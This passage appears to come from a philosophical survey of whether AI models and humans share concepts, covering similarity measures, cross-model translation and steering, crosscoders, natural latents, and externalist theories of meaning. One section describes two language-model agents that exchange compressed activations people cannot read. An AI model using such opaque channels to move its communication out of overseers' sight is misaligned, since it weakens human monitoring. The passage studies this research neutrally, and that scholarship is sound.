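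The judgements cover only a small fraction of the more than a billion ways to choose three objects from 1,854. The researchers therefore fitted a space to each group's judgements, in which every object has a position on 66 dimensions. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, such as one for how related an object is to animals and one for how fine-grained its pattern is. The models' spaces were strongly aligned with the human one, and with activity in areas of the human brain that respond to faces and places.

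This is direct evidence that a model can group ordinary objects much as people do. But the spaces came from the models' answers, not from their activations, so they do not show that any internal feature corresponds to a human concept. A model might also have learned from its training text which things people say are alike.

Comparisons with brain recordings don't rely on what people say, but the correlations can be very small. In one study that Ramidi and Scharp cite, He and colleagues recorded brain activity from people listening to stories and compared the similarities between words in the recordings with those in two older language models. The average correlations were about 0.086 and 0.057. They could be this low because brains and models have little in common, or because the recordings are noisy.

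We can only judge a score like this if we know how well people agree with one another. People's judgements differ too, and we can't reasonably expect a model to match a person more closely than other people do. The ExpertLens study therefore uses agreement between humans as its baseline. Koepke and colleagues used the agreement between two vision models in the same way. The publicity requirement also calls for this baseline, because the question is whether a model's concepts differ from a person's by more than one person's differ from another's.

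### From shared structure to shared meaning

Suppose that two models, or a model and a person, did arrange things in exactly the same way. One could then argue as follows:

1. What an item means is fixed by its similarities to all the other items.
2. The two systems have the same pattern of similarities.
3. So matching items in the two systems mean the same.

Ramidi and Scharp come close to the first step when they write that an activation carries information about meaning only through its relations to other activations. A small example shows what is wrong with it. Take three items with these similarities:

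| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Let A be "knife", B "soup" and C "kitchen". If we swap the meanings of A and B, every number in the table stays the same, so we can't tell from the table which is which. Two models could therefore have identical tables even though A means "knife" in one and "soup" in the other.

The swap works only because the table is symmetrical. If the similarity between A and C were 0.6, A would have similarities of 0.2 and 0.6, B would have 0.2 and 0.5, and C would have 0.6 and 0.5. No two items would have the same pair of similarities, so there would be only one way to match them.

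Real similarity structures may often be lopsided enough for this. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched vision models with language models without telling the computer which pictures went with which words. Ten categories can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, and checking them all gave up to 100 per cent correct matches. In a more practical version, the method classified 51.1 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In work by Roads and Love, the correct matching became easier to find as the number of concepts grew, because each concept then had more similarities to identify it by. Koepke and colleagues object that such successes come from small, restricted collections and do not carry over to real pictures and texts.

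Even a unique match doesn't establish what the items are about. Three musical sounds could also have similarities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. The only matching that fits the lopsided table would then pair one of the sounds with "knife", even though that sound doesn't mean "knife". So Fodor and Lepore's objection to Churchland still applies, however many items we add and however lopsided the structure is.

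We can repair the argument by requiring that the matching items also respond to the same things in the world. Most of the experiments already meet this requirement, because they use pictures with their own captions. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even this isn't enough. Two models might each produce the same activation for horses in bad light as for dogs. They would agree perfectly, but the disjunction problem would arise for both, because we couldn't tell from their agreement whether the response to horses is an error.

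Landau and Keren think that researchers must also identify which internal states carry the content, how those states contribute to success and failure at a task, and how the rest of the system uses them. The last requirement also matters for whether two models share content. One model might use an activation to name an animal, while another uses the corresponding activation to estimate how blurred a photograph is. If content depends on use, the two activations could have different contents even though the same pictures produce them and the models' similarity tables match.

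Landau and Keren cite Gröger and colleagues' work as support but describe it inaccurately. The work concerns accidental similarity between the activations of two models, and its calculation includes no property of the world. Landau and Keren say it proves that larger models have more accidental correlations between their activations and the properties under study. Their main argument doesn't need this support, since it would apply even if the agreement between models were perfect and far above chance.

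Similarity measures can still be evidence for or against a claim of shared meaning. If two models arrange the same photographs in unrelated ways, it would be hard to maintain that they have the same concepts of what the photographs show. Similar arrangements remove one reason for doubt, but how much they support the claim depends on why the arrangements are similar.

### What the agreement could come from

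The name of the Platonic hypothesis suggests that models agree because they have discovered how reality is organised. Ramidi and Scharp accept that representations have a common structure across languages, pictures, sounds and brain activity, but they reject this explanation of it. They distinguish five easily confused claims. They defend only the claim that a common structure exists. They take no position on whether it is growing, whether it represents the world accurately, or whether its accuracy is growing, and they reject the claim that it represents the fundamental level of reality.

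One of their reasons is that words can have matching places without referring to anything. Dragons don't exist, but the English and Portuguese words for a dragon are both close to the words for a serpent and a monster, and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents and monsters. Words such as "the" and "if" also don't seem to stand for things in the world. Other words describe how the world affects us. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in the same water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one, so "hot" may not refer to anything fundamental.

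These examples are effective against the view that every shared representation picks out something fundamental. They are weaker against Huh and colleagues' claim that models converge on a statistical model of the events that generate our data, because those events include people telling stories about dragons. Landau and Keren also note this modest reading of the hypothesis, but they point out that Huh and colleagues compare it to the idea that science converges on the truth, which suggests a stronger claim.

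Ramidi and Scharp's own explanation is that words, pixels and sounds occur together in patterns because the people who produced them experienced things together. Someone describing a hike uses "mountain" and "trail" in the same paragraph, and someone photographing it captures a mountain and a trail in the same frame. Language and vision models learn similar patterns because both learn from records that people made. On this account, a word's meaning depends partly on how its patterns came about, and similarity structure without the right causes would not be enough. This position is more defensible than the first step of the argument from structure, and it explains why the musical sound doesn't mean "knife".

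Ramidi and Scharp apply this idea to a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, in which a clever octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages of two people on separate islands. Bender and Koller say the octopus could never understand a message about coconuts, because it has never encountered a coconut. Ramidi and Scharp reply that an octopus with a camera could look for a mapping between its pictures and the islanders' words, and so work out what the words refer to. But if this reply works, it is because the camera connects the octopus to the world. With the text alone, the octopus would have a structure that could fit other subjects equally well, as in the musical example.

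*Reality and Practice* offers another non-Platonic reading, based on Wittgenstein's later work. It accepts the evidence for convergence and the mathematics, but observes that the mathematics compares only relations among items and so requires no ideal objects. On this reading, models converge on a system of use, which people maintain by describing, picturing and handling things under shared physical conditions. Because human practices change, the shared structure would reflect one period rather than a permanent endpoint.

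If the models agree because they were trained on shared human data, they are less independent of one another than we might assume from their number. Two language models trained on much of the same web text are like two newspapers that print the same agency report. Pictures and recordings also reflect people, since ordinary photographs record only the wavelengths that people can see, usually from about eye level, and microphones and audio formats suit human hearing. Gröger and colleagues' correction doesn't address this dependence, because shuffling the captions shows only that the agreement isn't due to chance.

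A common human source is a much bigger problem for the claim that models have found the structure of reality than for the claim that they share concepts with people. Children also learn most of their words from other people, and nobody doubts for that reason that they end up with the same concepts as their parents. It would be more worrying if models agreed with one another but not with people, because the agreement might then come from a peculiarity of how researchers train networks. Ramidi and Scharp suggest testing such possibilities in simulated worlds, where researchers know exactly what produced the pictures, sounds and descriptions and can change one of them at a time. They also suggest comparing models trained on data from different cultures, and comparing models with other species.

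## Translating between the representations of different models

A similarity score summarises how alike two models arrange the same inputs. A translation is more specific, because it pairs each state of one model with a state of the other, and researchers can test a pairing by putting the translated state to work. Let $a(x)$ be model A's activation for an input $x$, and let $g_B$ stand for the later layers of model B, which turn an activation into an output. A map $T$ from A's activations to B's preserves use if it meets two conditions:

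1. $g_B(T(a(x)))$ is the output that B would have given for $x$ itself.
2. A change to $a(x)$ has the corresponding effect in B after translation. If pushing A's activation in some direction makes A more likely to write "elephant", the translated push should do the same to B.

Under the rule of translatability, two features have the same content if a map of this kind carries one to the other. How well the rule works depends on the limits we put on the map.

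### How much the map may change

The maps researchers use differ greatly in strength. The last column gives the number of adjustable values in each map when each activation has 768 numbers.

| Map | What it can do | What it preserves | Adjustable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | reorder the numbers | every number | none, only a choice of order |
| Rotation | turn or reflect the whole space | all distances and angles | 294,528 |
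| Linear | also stretch and skew | sums of activations | 589,824 |
| Arbitrary | send any activation anywhere | nothing | no limit |

When a more flexible map fits two models' representations, the fit is weaker evidence that the representations are similar. Suppose model A has "cat" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0.8, 0.6), while model B has them at (1, 0) and (0, 1). No rotation can map A's pair onto B's, because rotations preserve angles and the cosine between the two words is 0.8 in A and 0 in B. A linear map can, but it could have done so wherever B had put the two words, because A's two vectors don't lie on the same line. Similarly, a linear map on activations with 768 numbers can usually fit 768 matched pairs perfectly even if the two models have nothing in common. Evidence of similarity therefore has to come from items not used to fit the map. In the small example, the linear map sends A's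 "car", at (0, 1), to about (−1.33, 1.67), and we can check whether B's "car" is near that point.

Failure to translate between two models' representations is most informative when the kind of map tried is flexible. Rescaling one number in every activation leaves a model's behaviour unchanged if the next layer's weights compensate. A linear map can convert the old activations to the new ones, but a rotation cannot. So two models may have the same contents even if no rotation translates between them.

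If any map from model A's activations to model B's is allowed, a successful translation almost always exists. Suppose A never gives the same activation to two different inputs. Then we can map A's activation for each input $x$ to B's activation for $x$, and B's later layers will compute exactly what they would if B were given $x$. This works even if both models have random weights, because the map is just a lookup table, and filling in the entry for a new input requires running both models on it.

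### Why interventions are not enough

The lookup table meets the first condition on use, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the second condition doesn't exclude such tricks either. They studied maps between a network and an algorithm that researchers think the network might follow. In one task, a model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses a single intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then answers with the other person.

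To test whether a network follows this algorithm, the researchers translate an activation into a form where one part is supposed to hold the variable. They replace that part with its value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, translate the result back, and let the network finish. The algorithm would now answer "Kristi". The score is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

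Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, any network passes this test for any algorithm if the maps are unrestricted. The assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, no layer loses information about the input, every layer can still lead to every output, the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and the network solves the task. They argue that real models come close enough to meeting all five.

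The researchers then trained flexible maps on Pythia language models with random weights. These models cannot do the task at all, yet the swaps succeeded 100 per cent of the time. With maps limited to rotations (which the researchers call linear), only the fully trained model came close to that rate. The largest model they tested began to learn the task around training step 3,000, and progressively simpler maps sufficed as training went on. A perfect score with a flexible map can therefore reflect what the map has learned rather than what the model has learned.

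The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues note that the map in their proof depends on complete information about the network and its states, and there is no guarantee that it could be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs. But restricting the map to a linear one may miss information, since some networks may encode it in ways that no linear map can capture. The researchers know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. In a comparison of two models, it is therefore a substantial finding that a rotation fitted on some words works on the others, but nearly worthless to show only that some translation exists.

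### Translation without matched texts

Embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, provide the most striking translations so far. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between such models without knowing which embeddings came from the same text. Their method, vec2vec, uses small networks to carry each model's embeddings into a common space and out again. Training adjusts these networks towards four goals:

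- Translated embeddings should be hard to distinguish from the target model's own, as judged by another network that training improves at the same time.
- An embedding that enters the common space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged.
- So should one that goes to the other model and back.
- Similarities among a batch of embeddings should survive translation.

The researchers gave the method embeddings of a million passages from each model, with no passage in both sets. To test it, they translated an embedding and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates in the other model came from the same text. Three of the five main models were built on the same earlier network, BERT, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. The other 14 pairings of source and target model are the real test, because their untranslated embeddings matched no better than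 chance.

| Texts | Candidates | Correct text ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Search questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |

Jha and colleagues conclude that text models share a universal structure. The results for medical records count against the strongest reading of that claim, because a universal translation should not depend so much on the subject of the text. The accuracy of translations to and from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. The method was also unstable, so the researchers chose the best of several training runs.

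Their networks are flexible maps, but Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, got similar results with a map that is nearly a rotation. He grouped each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, then matched the clusters across the two models so that the similarities among them agreed as closely as possible. He used the matched clusters as landmarks to pair individual embeddings, fitted a rotation to those pairs, and refined it repeatedly. On texts of the same kind as in training, the correct match ranked first 96 to 100 per cent of the time. The method needed 60,000 texts instead of two million, and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. This is better evidence of a common structure than the original result, because a near-rotation can do little to create structure that isn't already there. But Dar tested only one kind of text, so his result doesn't resolve the doubt raised by the medical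 records.

Translated embeddings also keep some of their use. Jha and colleagues ran a tool that reconstructs text from embeddings on translated embeddings of emails. For some pairs of models, a language model judged that the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80 per cent of the emails. However, an embedding is a summary for searching and sorting, and it only needs to be distinctive for someone to find the right text among thousands. Testing the second condition on use requires experiments inside models.

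### Carrying a push from one model to another

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested that condition directly. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to write the word immediately or later in the text, averaged over many passages. They fitted one rotation between two models' directions on 6,000 words and used it to translate the directions for 300 others. Across language models, the translated directions had 92 per cent of the steering effect of the best linear map.

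They then took the direction for "elephant" minus the direction for "dog" from a version of Llama 3.1 trained only on text, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL, which also accepts pictures. They had not used either word to fit the rotation. When they added the result to the part of Qwen's activations that represents a photograph of a dog, Qwen answered that the picture showed an elephant. The change occurred only where they had added the direction.

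Qwen's training had already connected pictures with words, so the researchers repeated the test on image classifiers that sort pictures into 1,000 categories and had never processed text. A rotation fitted on fewer than 600 category names let Llama-style word directions steer the classifiers towards categories left out of the fitting, and it also worked in reverse.

These are the strongest results on translatability so far, because they combine a weak map with new words and a test of use. The 92 per cent figure compares one translation with another, so it is little evidence of how a translated direction compares with the receiving model's own. The researchers also chose directions by their effect on particular words and paired them by spelling or category name. Their results therefore show that tendencies to produce particular words are arranged similarly across models, once a person has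 matched the labels. They don't establish whether features that nobody has labelled could be translated in the same way.

A recent theorem may explain why rotations work so well. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. If two such networks receive different kinds of data about the same world, and their pairs of views relate the same states of that world, they learn the same representations up to a rotation. Language models learn by a different method, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

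### What a rotation leaves behind

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares 44 vision and language models by the direction from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", after aligning the models with a rotation. The average cosine was 0.91 between two language models, 0.73 between two vision models and 0.49 between a vision and a language model. For single concepts, the averages were 0.36, 0.41 and 0.25. A constant shift would produce such a gap, because moving every point by the same amount changes each point's direction from the origin but not the directions between points. Before the rotation, the researchers also rescaled each model's activations to vary equally in every direction, so the complete map involves more than a rotation.

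Shang and colleagues divide each model's representation into a shared part, which aligns across models, and a "private" part, which does not. They take the private part to hold special abilities, such as one vision model's sensitivity to fine detail. "Private" here describes the vehicle, the internal form that carries the content, rather than the content itself. A stronger map might match the private part to a counterpart that the rotation missed. They also describe a way to import such abilities from one model into another, and content that a second model can acquire and use is not private to the first.

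### One dictionary for several models

Rather than translate between two finished dictionaries, researchers can train a single dictionary on several models at once. Anthropic introduced one design, the crosscoder, in 2024. It reads two models' activations for the same text and produces one list of coefficients. Each feature $i$ has a separate direction $d_i^m$ in each model $m$, and training minimises

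$$\sum_m \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^m \rVert$$

Researchers count a feature as shared if its direction has a similar length in both models, and as specific to one model if the length is close to zero in the other.

Universal sparse autoencoders, which Thasarathan and colleagues proposed in 2025 for vision models, have a stricter design. Each training step encodes the activation of just one model as coefficients, then uses them to reconstruct the activations of all the models. A feature can therefore improve the reconstruction of the other models only if its activity in one model predicts something in theirs. This makes the method good at finding shared features but poor at finding features specific to one model.

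Crosscoders can find both shared and model-specific features, but some features that appear specific to one model are present in both. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a language model with a version of it trained for conversation, and found that the training penalty made many features seem to belong only to the conversational version. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the conversational model's activation and 0.2 to the original's, with a coefficient of 1 and a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.5$. The best length for each model's direction is the true contribution minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if that would be negative. The lengths are then 0.75 and 0, so the feature looks absent from the original model even though it is there.

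The penalty can also split a shared feature in two. One feature with a length of 1 in both models has a penalty of $2\lambda$. Two features that are active on the same texts, each with a length of 1 in one model and 0 in the other, have a combined penalty of $\lambda + \lambda$, so the penalty doesn't favour the single shared feature. Limiting the number of active features instead does favour it, because it counts once and the pair counts twice. Minder and colleagues found that this change removed much of the problem. A feature that appears in only one model's column of a joint dictionary may therefore be an artefact, and researchers should look for it in the other model by independent means.

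*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) avoids joint training by comparing units through a third model. The researchers take the pictures that activate a unit most strongly, about 30 of them, and crop each to the part most relevant to the activation. They pass these through a model such as CLIP and average the results, which gives every unit of every network a position in one space. To compare two networks, they find each unit's nearest counterpart in the other network and average the cosine similarities. The score depends on the direction of comparison. If one network has units for bridges and tunnels and the other only for bridges, every unit in the second has a close counterpart in the first, but the first network's tunnel units have none in the second.

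This method loses any distinction that CLIP doesn't make, just as translating from Finnish into Korean through English loses distinctions that English lacks. If CLIP places two kinds of skin mark close together, a unit that detects one kind will look like a duplicate of a unit that detects the other. The method also relies on the examples that activate each unit most strongly, and such examples made the Golden Gate Bridge feature look tidier than it was. It doesn't test whether one unit could replace the other.

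### When a translation is guaranteed

All these methods look for a translation and report how well it works. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one must exist. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some data but may explain them differently. Each explanation involves a latent, a quantity that the agent doesn't observe directly, such as the temperature behind a set of measurements. The data come in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

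- Mediation: once we know $\Lambda$, neither part of the data provides any further information about the other, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- Redundancy: we can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

If Alice's latent is natural, then it is a function of any latent of Bob's that meets the first condition. Bob's latent must contain everything the two parts have in common, and that includes Alice's latent, since it can be recovered from either part. This guarantee requires redundancy because Bob might use the whole of $X_1$ or the whole of $X_2$ as his latent. Either choice trivially meets the first condition, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from each.

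Suppose we flip a coin with an unknown bias 1,000 times and split the results into two halves. Once we know the bias, the first 500 flips don't help us predict the rest, so the bias meets the first condition exactly. It meets the second only approximately, because estimating the bias from either half leaves a standard error of up to $\sqrt{0.25/500} \approx 0.022$. If Alice thinks in terms of bias, and Bob has no concept of bias but remembers the first 500 results in order, she can recover her concept from his memory by counting heads. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the guarantee still holds approximately when the second condition does.

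Other ways of describing the coin fail one condition or both.

| Alice's latent | Makes the halves independent | Recoverable from either half |
|---|---|---|
| The bias | yes | to within about 0.02 |
| Whether the bias is above one half | no | nearly always |
| The bias and the result of the first flip | yes | no |
| The result of the first flip | no | no |

The second latent is too coarse. Redundancy is enough for Alice to find it in Bob's mind, but Bob could not recover the bias from her latent. The last two latents include a detail that left a trace in only one place. Outside the coin example, the temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions, since you can estimate it from any sizeable portion of the gas. "Things that happened to be in my pocket last Tuesday" would fail, because you can't tell from a key or a coin that it belongs to the group.

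A latent that fails on redundancy isn't guaranteed to have a translation, but one may still exist. An example is the earlier unit that is active on clean round drawings and fuzzy square ones. If shape and outline vary independently, neither one alone is enough to tell whether a drawing is "matched" (clean and round, or fuzzy and square), so the concept fails on redundancy. But anyone with the concepts "round" and "clean" can compute it.

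The theorem applies less directly to real models. Two models rarely make the same predictions, and a vision model and a language model don't receive the same data. The theorem also allows the function of Bob's latent to be any map, however complicated. If Bob's activation retains everything about the input, as Sutter and colleagues assume, then every property of the input, natural or not, is a function of that activation. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will tend to represent natural latents explicitly, which would make the map simpler, but they offer this as an intuition and not as part of the proof.

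### Rival translations

Quine argued that conflicting translations can each fit all the evidence. In his best-known example, a linguist learning an unfamiliar language hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are its undetached parts and a brief stage of its life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating the word for "same". A rival who translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" could translate that word as "belongs with", and both translations would predict the same answers. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

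Someone who translates between networks has advantages over Quine's linguist, including being able to change one internal state and observe the result. Several constraints reduce the number of rival maps. One simple map has to work for all the words at once, including words left out of the fitting. It has to work for interventions as well as ordinary activations. It also has to preserve how words combine, so that its translations of "brown" and "dog" are consistent with its translation of "brown dog". A map that swapped "knife" and "soup" might match a symmetrical table of similarities, but it would fail when someone used it to steer a model. Quine could reply that simplicity is a matter of convenience, and that a complicated map which passes every test is no less correct. Sutter and colleagues' dilemma partly supports this reply.

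None of these constraints affects the rabbit example. Suppose a rotation carries Llama's direction for "rabbit" to Qwen's, and steering confirms the match. The match would be just as good if both directions meant "undetached rabbit parts". Naturalness doesn't help either, because "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" apply in exactly the same situations and so carry the same information. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (Giunti and Garavaglia, 2026) specifies how meanings could be assigned consistently throughout a network, but leaves open what would make one assignment correct. So a translation between models can support the claim that two features share a meaning, even if Quine was right that nothing in the two models determines which meaning that is.

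### A code that machines share and people cannot read

If two machines can exchange states that no person understands, they seem to share something that we can't access. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*. One language model plans how to complete a household task in a text-based game, and a second model carries out the plan. The first model sends its last-layer activation for each word of the plan, rather than the English text, and a small trained network adapts these activations for the second model.

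With the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 as receiver, the pair completed 70.5 per cent of tasks of a familiar kind. The rate fell to 64.3 per cent when the researchers sent the English plan instead, and to 62.1 per cent with no message. It was 61.4 per cent when the message came from a different task, so the receiver was using the message's content. On a set of mathematics problems, a model trained on written reasoning did slightly better overall than the pair. Qwen could also send activations to Llama, which then completed 71 per cent of the familiar tasks.

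This result may not show that Qwen and Llama already had the same concepts, because the map between them is powerful. The researchers trained the receiver together with the adapter, and part of the training rewarded it for responding differently to the right message and a wrong one. Llama may have learned Qwen's code as a person learns a foreign language, which would show that the content can be shared, but not that the two models shared it beforehand.

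The full messages are fairly easy to interpret, because each activation comes from the point at which the sender was about to write a particular word, and training encouraged the receiver to act as it would have acted on the English plan. Compressed messages are harder. The sender produces as few as eight activations without writing any words, so there is no matching text to look up.

Even so, the code has a standard of correctness outside either machine, because a message fails if it sends the receiver to the wrong cupboard. The code is more like Wittgenstein's diary in a personal code than his diary of a private sensation. Researchers could begin to decipher it much as Quine's linguist began, by delivering one message in many situations and recording what the receiver does. They could also alter the message a little at a time. They might find that some differences between messages change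 what the receiver does but correspond to no distinction that people currently make. The two machines would then share a concept that people lack, and people would have to learn it before they could translate it.

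## Whether a model's features take their meaning from the people who wrote its data

A rotation may map one model's direction for "rabbit" onto another's without settling whether both mean rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. The answer may depend on the people who wrote "rabbit" in the training text and the animals they were writing about. Externalists hold that what a word or thought means depends partly on facts outside the thinker. If they are right, being identical inside is neither necessary nor sufficient for two thinkers to share a concept.

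### Water, elms and arthritis

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam set out the best-known argument for externalism in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is exactly like Earth except that its lakes and rain consist of a liquid with a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ tastes like water, quenches thirst and is called "water" by the people there. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth might have had the same thoughts, feelings and inner monologue. Yet according to Putnam, Oscar's word "water" referred to H₂O and his double's referred to XYZ, because each man used the word for whatever was the same liquid as the stuff around him. So a speaker's psychological state does not determine what their words refer to.

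According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, the argument depends on the intuition that XYZ is not water. Someone who thinks anything that behaves like water is water can resist it. But Putnam also gave an example without science fiction. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and he associated the same things with both. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he could rely on speakers who knew the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour, and compared words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than to a hammer.

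In 1979 Tyler Burge made a similar argument about a man who has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it. The man tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor says this can't happen, since arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge concludes that the man had the same concept as the doctor all along and a false belief about it. He then imagines the man with the same body and the same experiences in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including some in the thigh. In that community the man's remark could be true, but it would not be about arthritis.

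Burge's patient and his doctor share a concept despite their different beliefs, which holists found so hard to explain. Some philosophers still locate meaning in the role a concept plays in one person's reasoning, so the philosopher Sarah Sawyer exaggerates when she says in the New Statesman (2025) that "we're all externalists now." Putnam preferred to say that "water" has different meanings on the two planets, but he noted a milder way to describe his example. "I" refers to a different person depending on who says it, but we normally say that it has one meaning, and we could say the same about "water." On this description, the two Oscars share something that deserves to be called meaning, even though their words refer to different things.

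For networks, externalism implies that we should find out whom two models learned from before we compare their features. All the comparisons described so far look at what is inside the models or at how they behave. If Burge is right, two features could match perfectly and still differ in content, or have little in common and still share it. Comparisons remain useful when we know that two models learned from the same people. If both were trained on the same pages about coffee, and each has a feature that is active on texts about coffee in several languages, we have little reason to suspect that one of the features is about some Twin Earth drink. But part of the evidence is then the common source, which the comparisons don't measure.

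### How a chatbot could borrow our concepts

The philosopher Patrick Butlin applied externalism to machines in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. He asked whether a system that deals with the world only through text could share our concepts, and took a medical chatbot as his example. His argument has seven steps:

1. A system understands a word only if it has a concept that refers to what the word refers to.
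2. To have the concept of skin, a system needs states that represent skin, and must be able to recombine them. If it can represent that the skin is red and the plant is green, it can also represent that the skin is green.
3. What a system's states represent depends on what the system is for. A diagnosis succeeds or fails depending on the state of somebody's skin, so a chatbot that gives diagnoses will probably represent skin.
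4. Such a chatbot would work better if it could recombine its states, because swelling matters in an ankle and in an abdomen.
5. When a thinker associates a concept with a word, the public meaning of the word helps determine what the concept refers to, even if the thinker understands the thing badly.
6. Whatever makes this true of people would also work for chatbots.
7. So chatbots could share our concepts.

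To support the sixth step, Butlin gives three accounts of how people borrow meanings. The first is that they defer to those who know better. A good chatbot that called a marker-pen drawing on someone's arm a "tattoo" would change its use of the word if the user corrected it. The second is that people treat a word and their own concept as having to refer to the same thing. Someone who hears that there is an architectural genre called "prairie style" immediately has a concept that refers to it. The third is that people use one another as instruments. A walker who knows that a curlew is near only because a friend mentions it still has a state that tracks curlews, and a chatbot could track headaches through its users' reports.

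An obvious objection is that a chatbot has never had a headache. Butlin replies that a chatbot could have excellent textbook knowledge with no experience, the reverse of the patient in Burge's example. He compares it to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows all the science of colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. She surely understands "rashes are typically red". There might be a second concept of red that only people who have seen the colour can have, but she doesn't need it to understand the sentence.

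Butlin denied that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, shared our concepts. Its designers had shaped it only to continue text, so he argued that its states represented words rather than things such as skin. GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of the questions in a trivia test correctly, but he thought it could do so by representing that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. His argument applies less clearly to chatbots, which developers make by training a language model further to give good answers. It does not settle whether this further training changes what the model's existing states represent, or which of the network's many features would be the chatbot's concept of skin.

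Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, set a lower bar for a machine's words to refer to things. They think that externalists built their theories around human psychology and should remove the parts that only people could satisfy. In their account of names, a system can use a name to refer to the dominant causal source of the information it linked to that name in training, without needing to defer to anyone. If most of what a model has linked to "Peano" goes back to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, "Peano" in its output refers to him, even if much of the information is false.

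Cappelen and Dever argue that the environment and society determine the content of an AI system's output, and they criticise researchers who look for that content in the computation. But they leave the content of internal states for later work. An interpretability researcher who accepts their account of words would still have to look inside the network to find out which state, if any, has the right history.

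### The argument that outputs mean nothing

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject both proposals. They argue that words mean something on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the animal. Everyone else sees that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. What she said still seems false, so her intention must have helped determine what "bat" meant in her sentence. Hattangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and a speaker has to be using one of them. A thought about the animal that leads Sita to speak is enough for the intention, even if she has no conscious plan.

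The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen think that a model can defer to a community's use of a word without intending to. A model learned "Peano" from people who used the name for Peano, and in their view that history is enough for the model's word to refer to him. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer with an example of Kripke's. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark also got the name from a community, but does not use it to refer to the emperor. Kripke said that to borrow a name, a speaker must intend to use it as others do.

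The aardvark example seems to show less than the argument requires. The owner breaks the chain by making a new decision about the name, but it does not follow that everyone who leaves the chain unbroken has also made a decision. A model that writes "Napoleon" in sentences about Waterloo has not given the name to anything new.

They argue that language models lack intentions because the models receive pieces of words that often aren't units of meaning, encode "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket, and are trained to predict tokens. The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector the network looks up at the start. Later layers add information from the surrounding text, so the activations for "bat" can differ between the two subjects. This also weakens their objection to dominant causal sources, that a model has a single vector for "Muhammad" although millions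 of people have that name.

Hattangadi and Schoubye hold that an intention is implicit in the fact that a thought explains what a speaker says. The Dallas experiment comes close to showing an intention by that standard. Swapping Claude's Texas features for California features changed the capital it named, so an internal state that appears to be about a place explained its words. Hattangadi and Schoubye could reply that those features represent patterns among word pieces, not Texas. The dispute about intentions would then depend on what features represent, so it could not settle that question.

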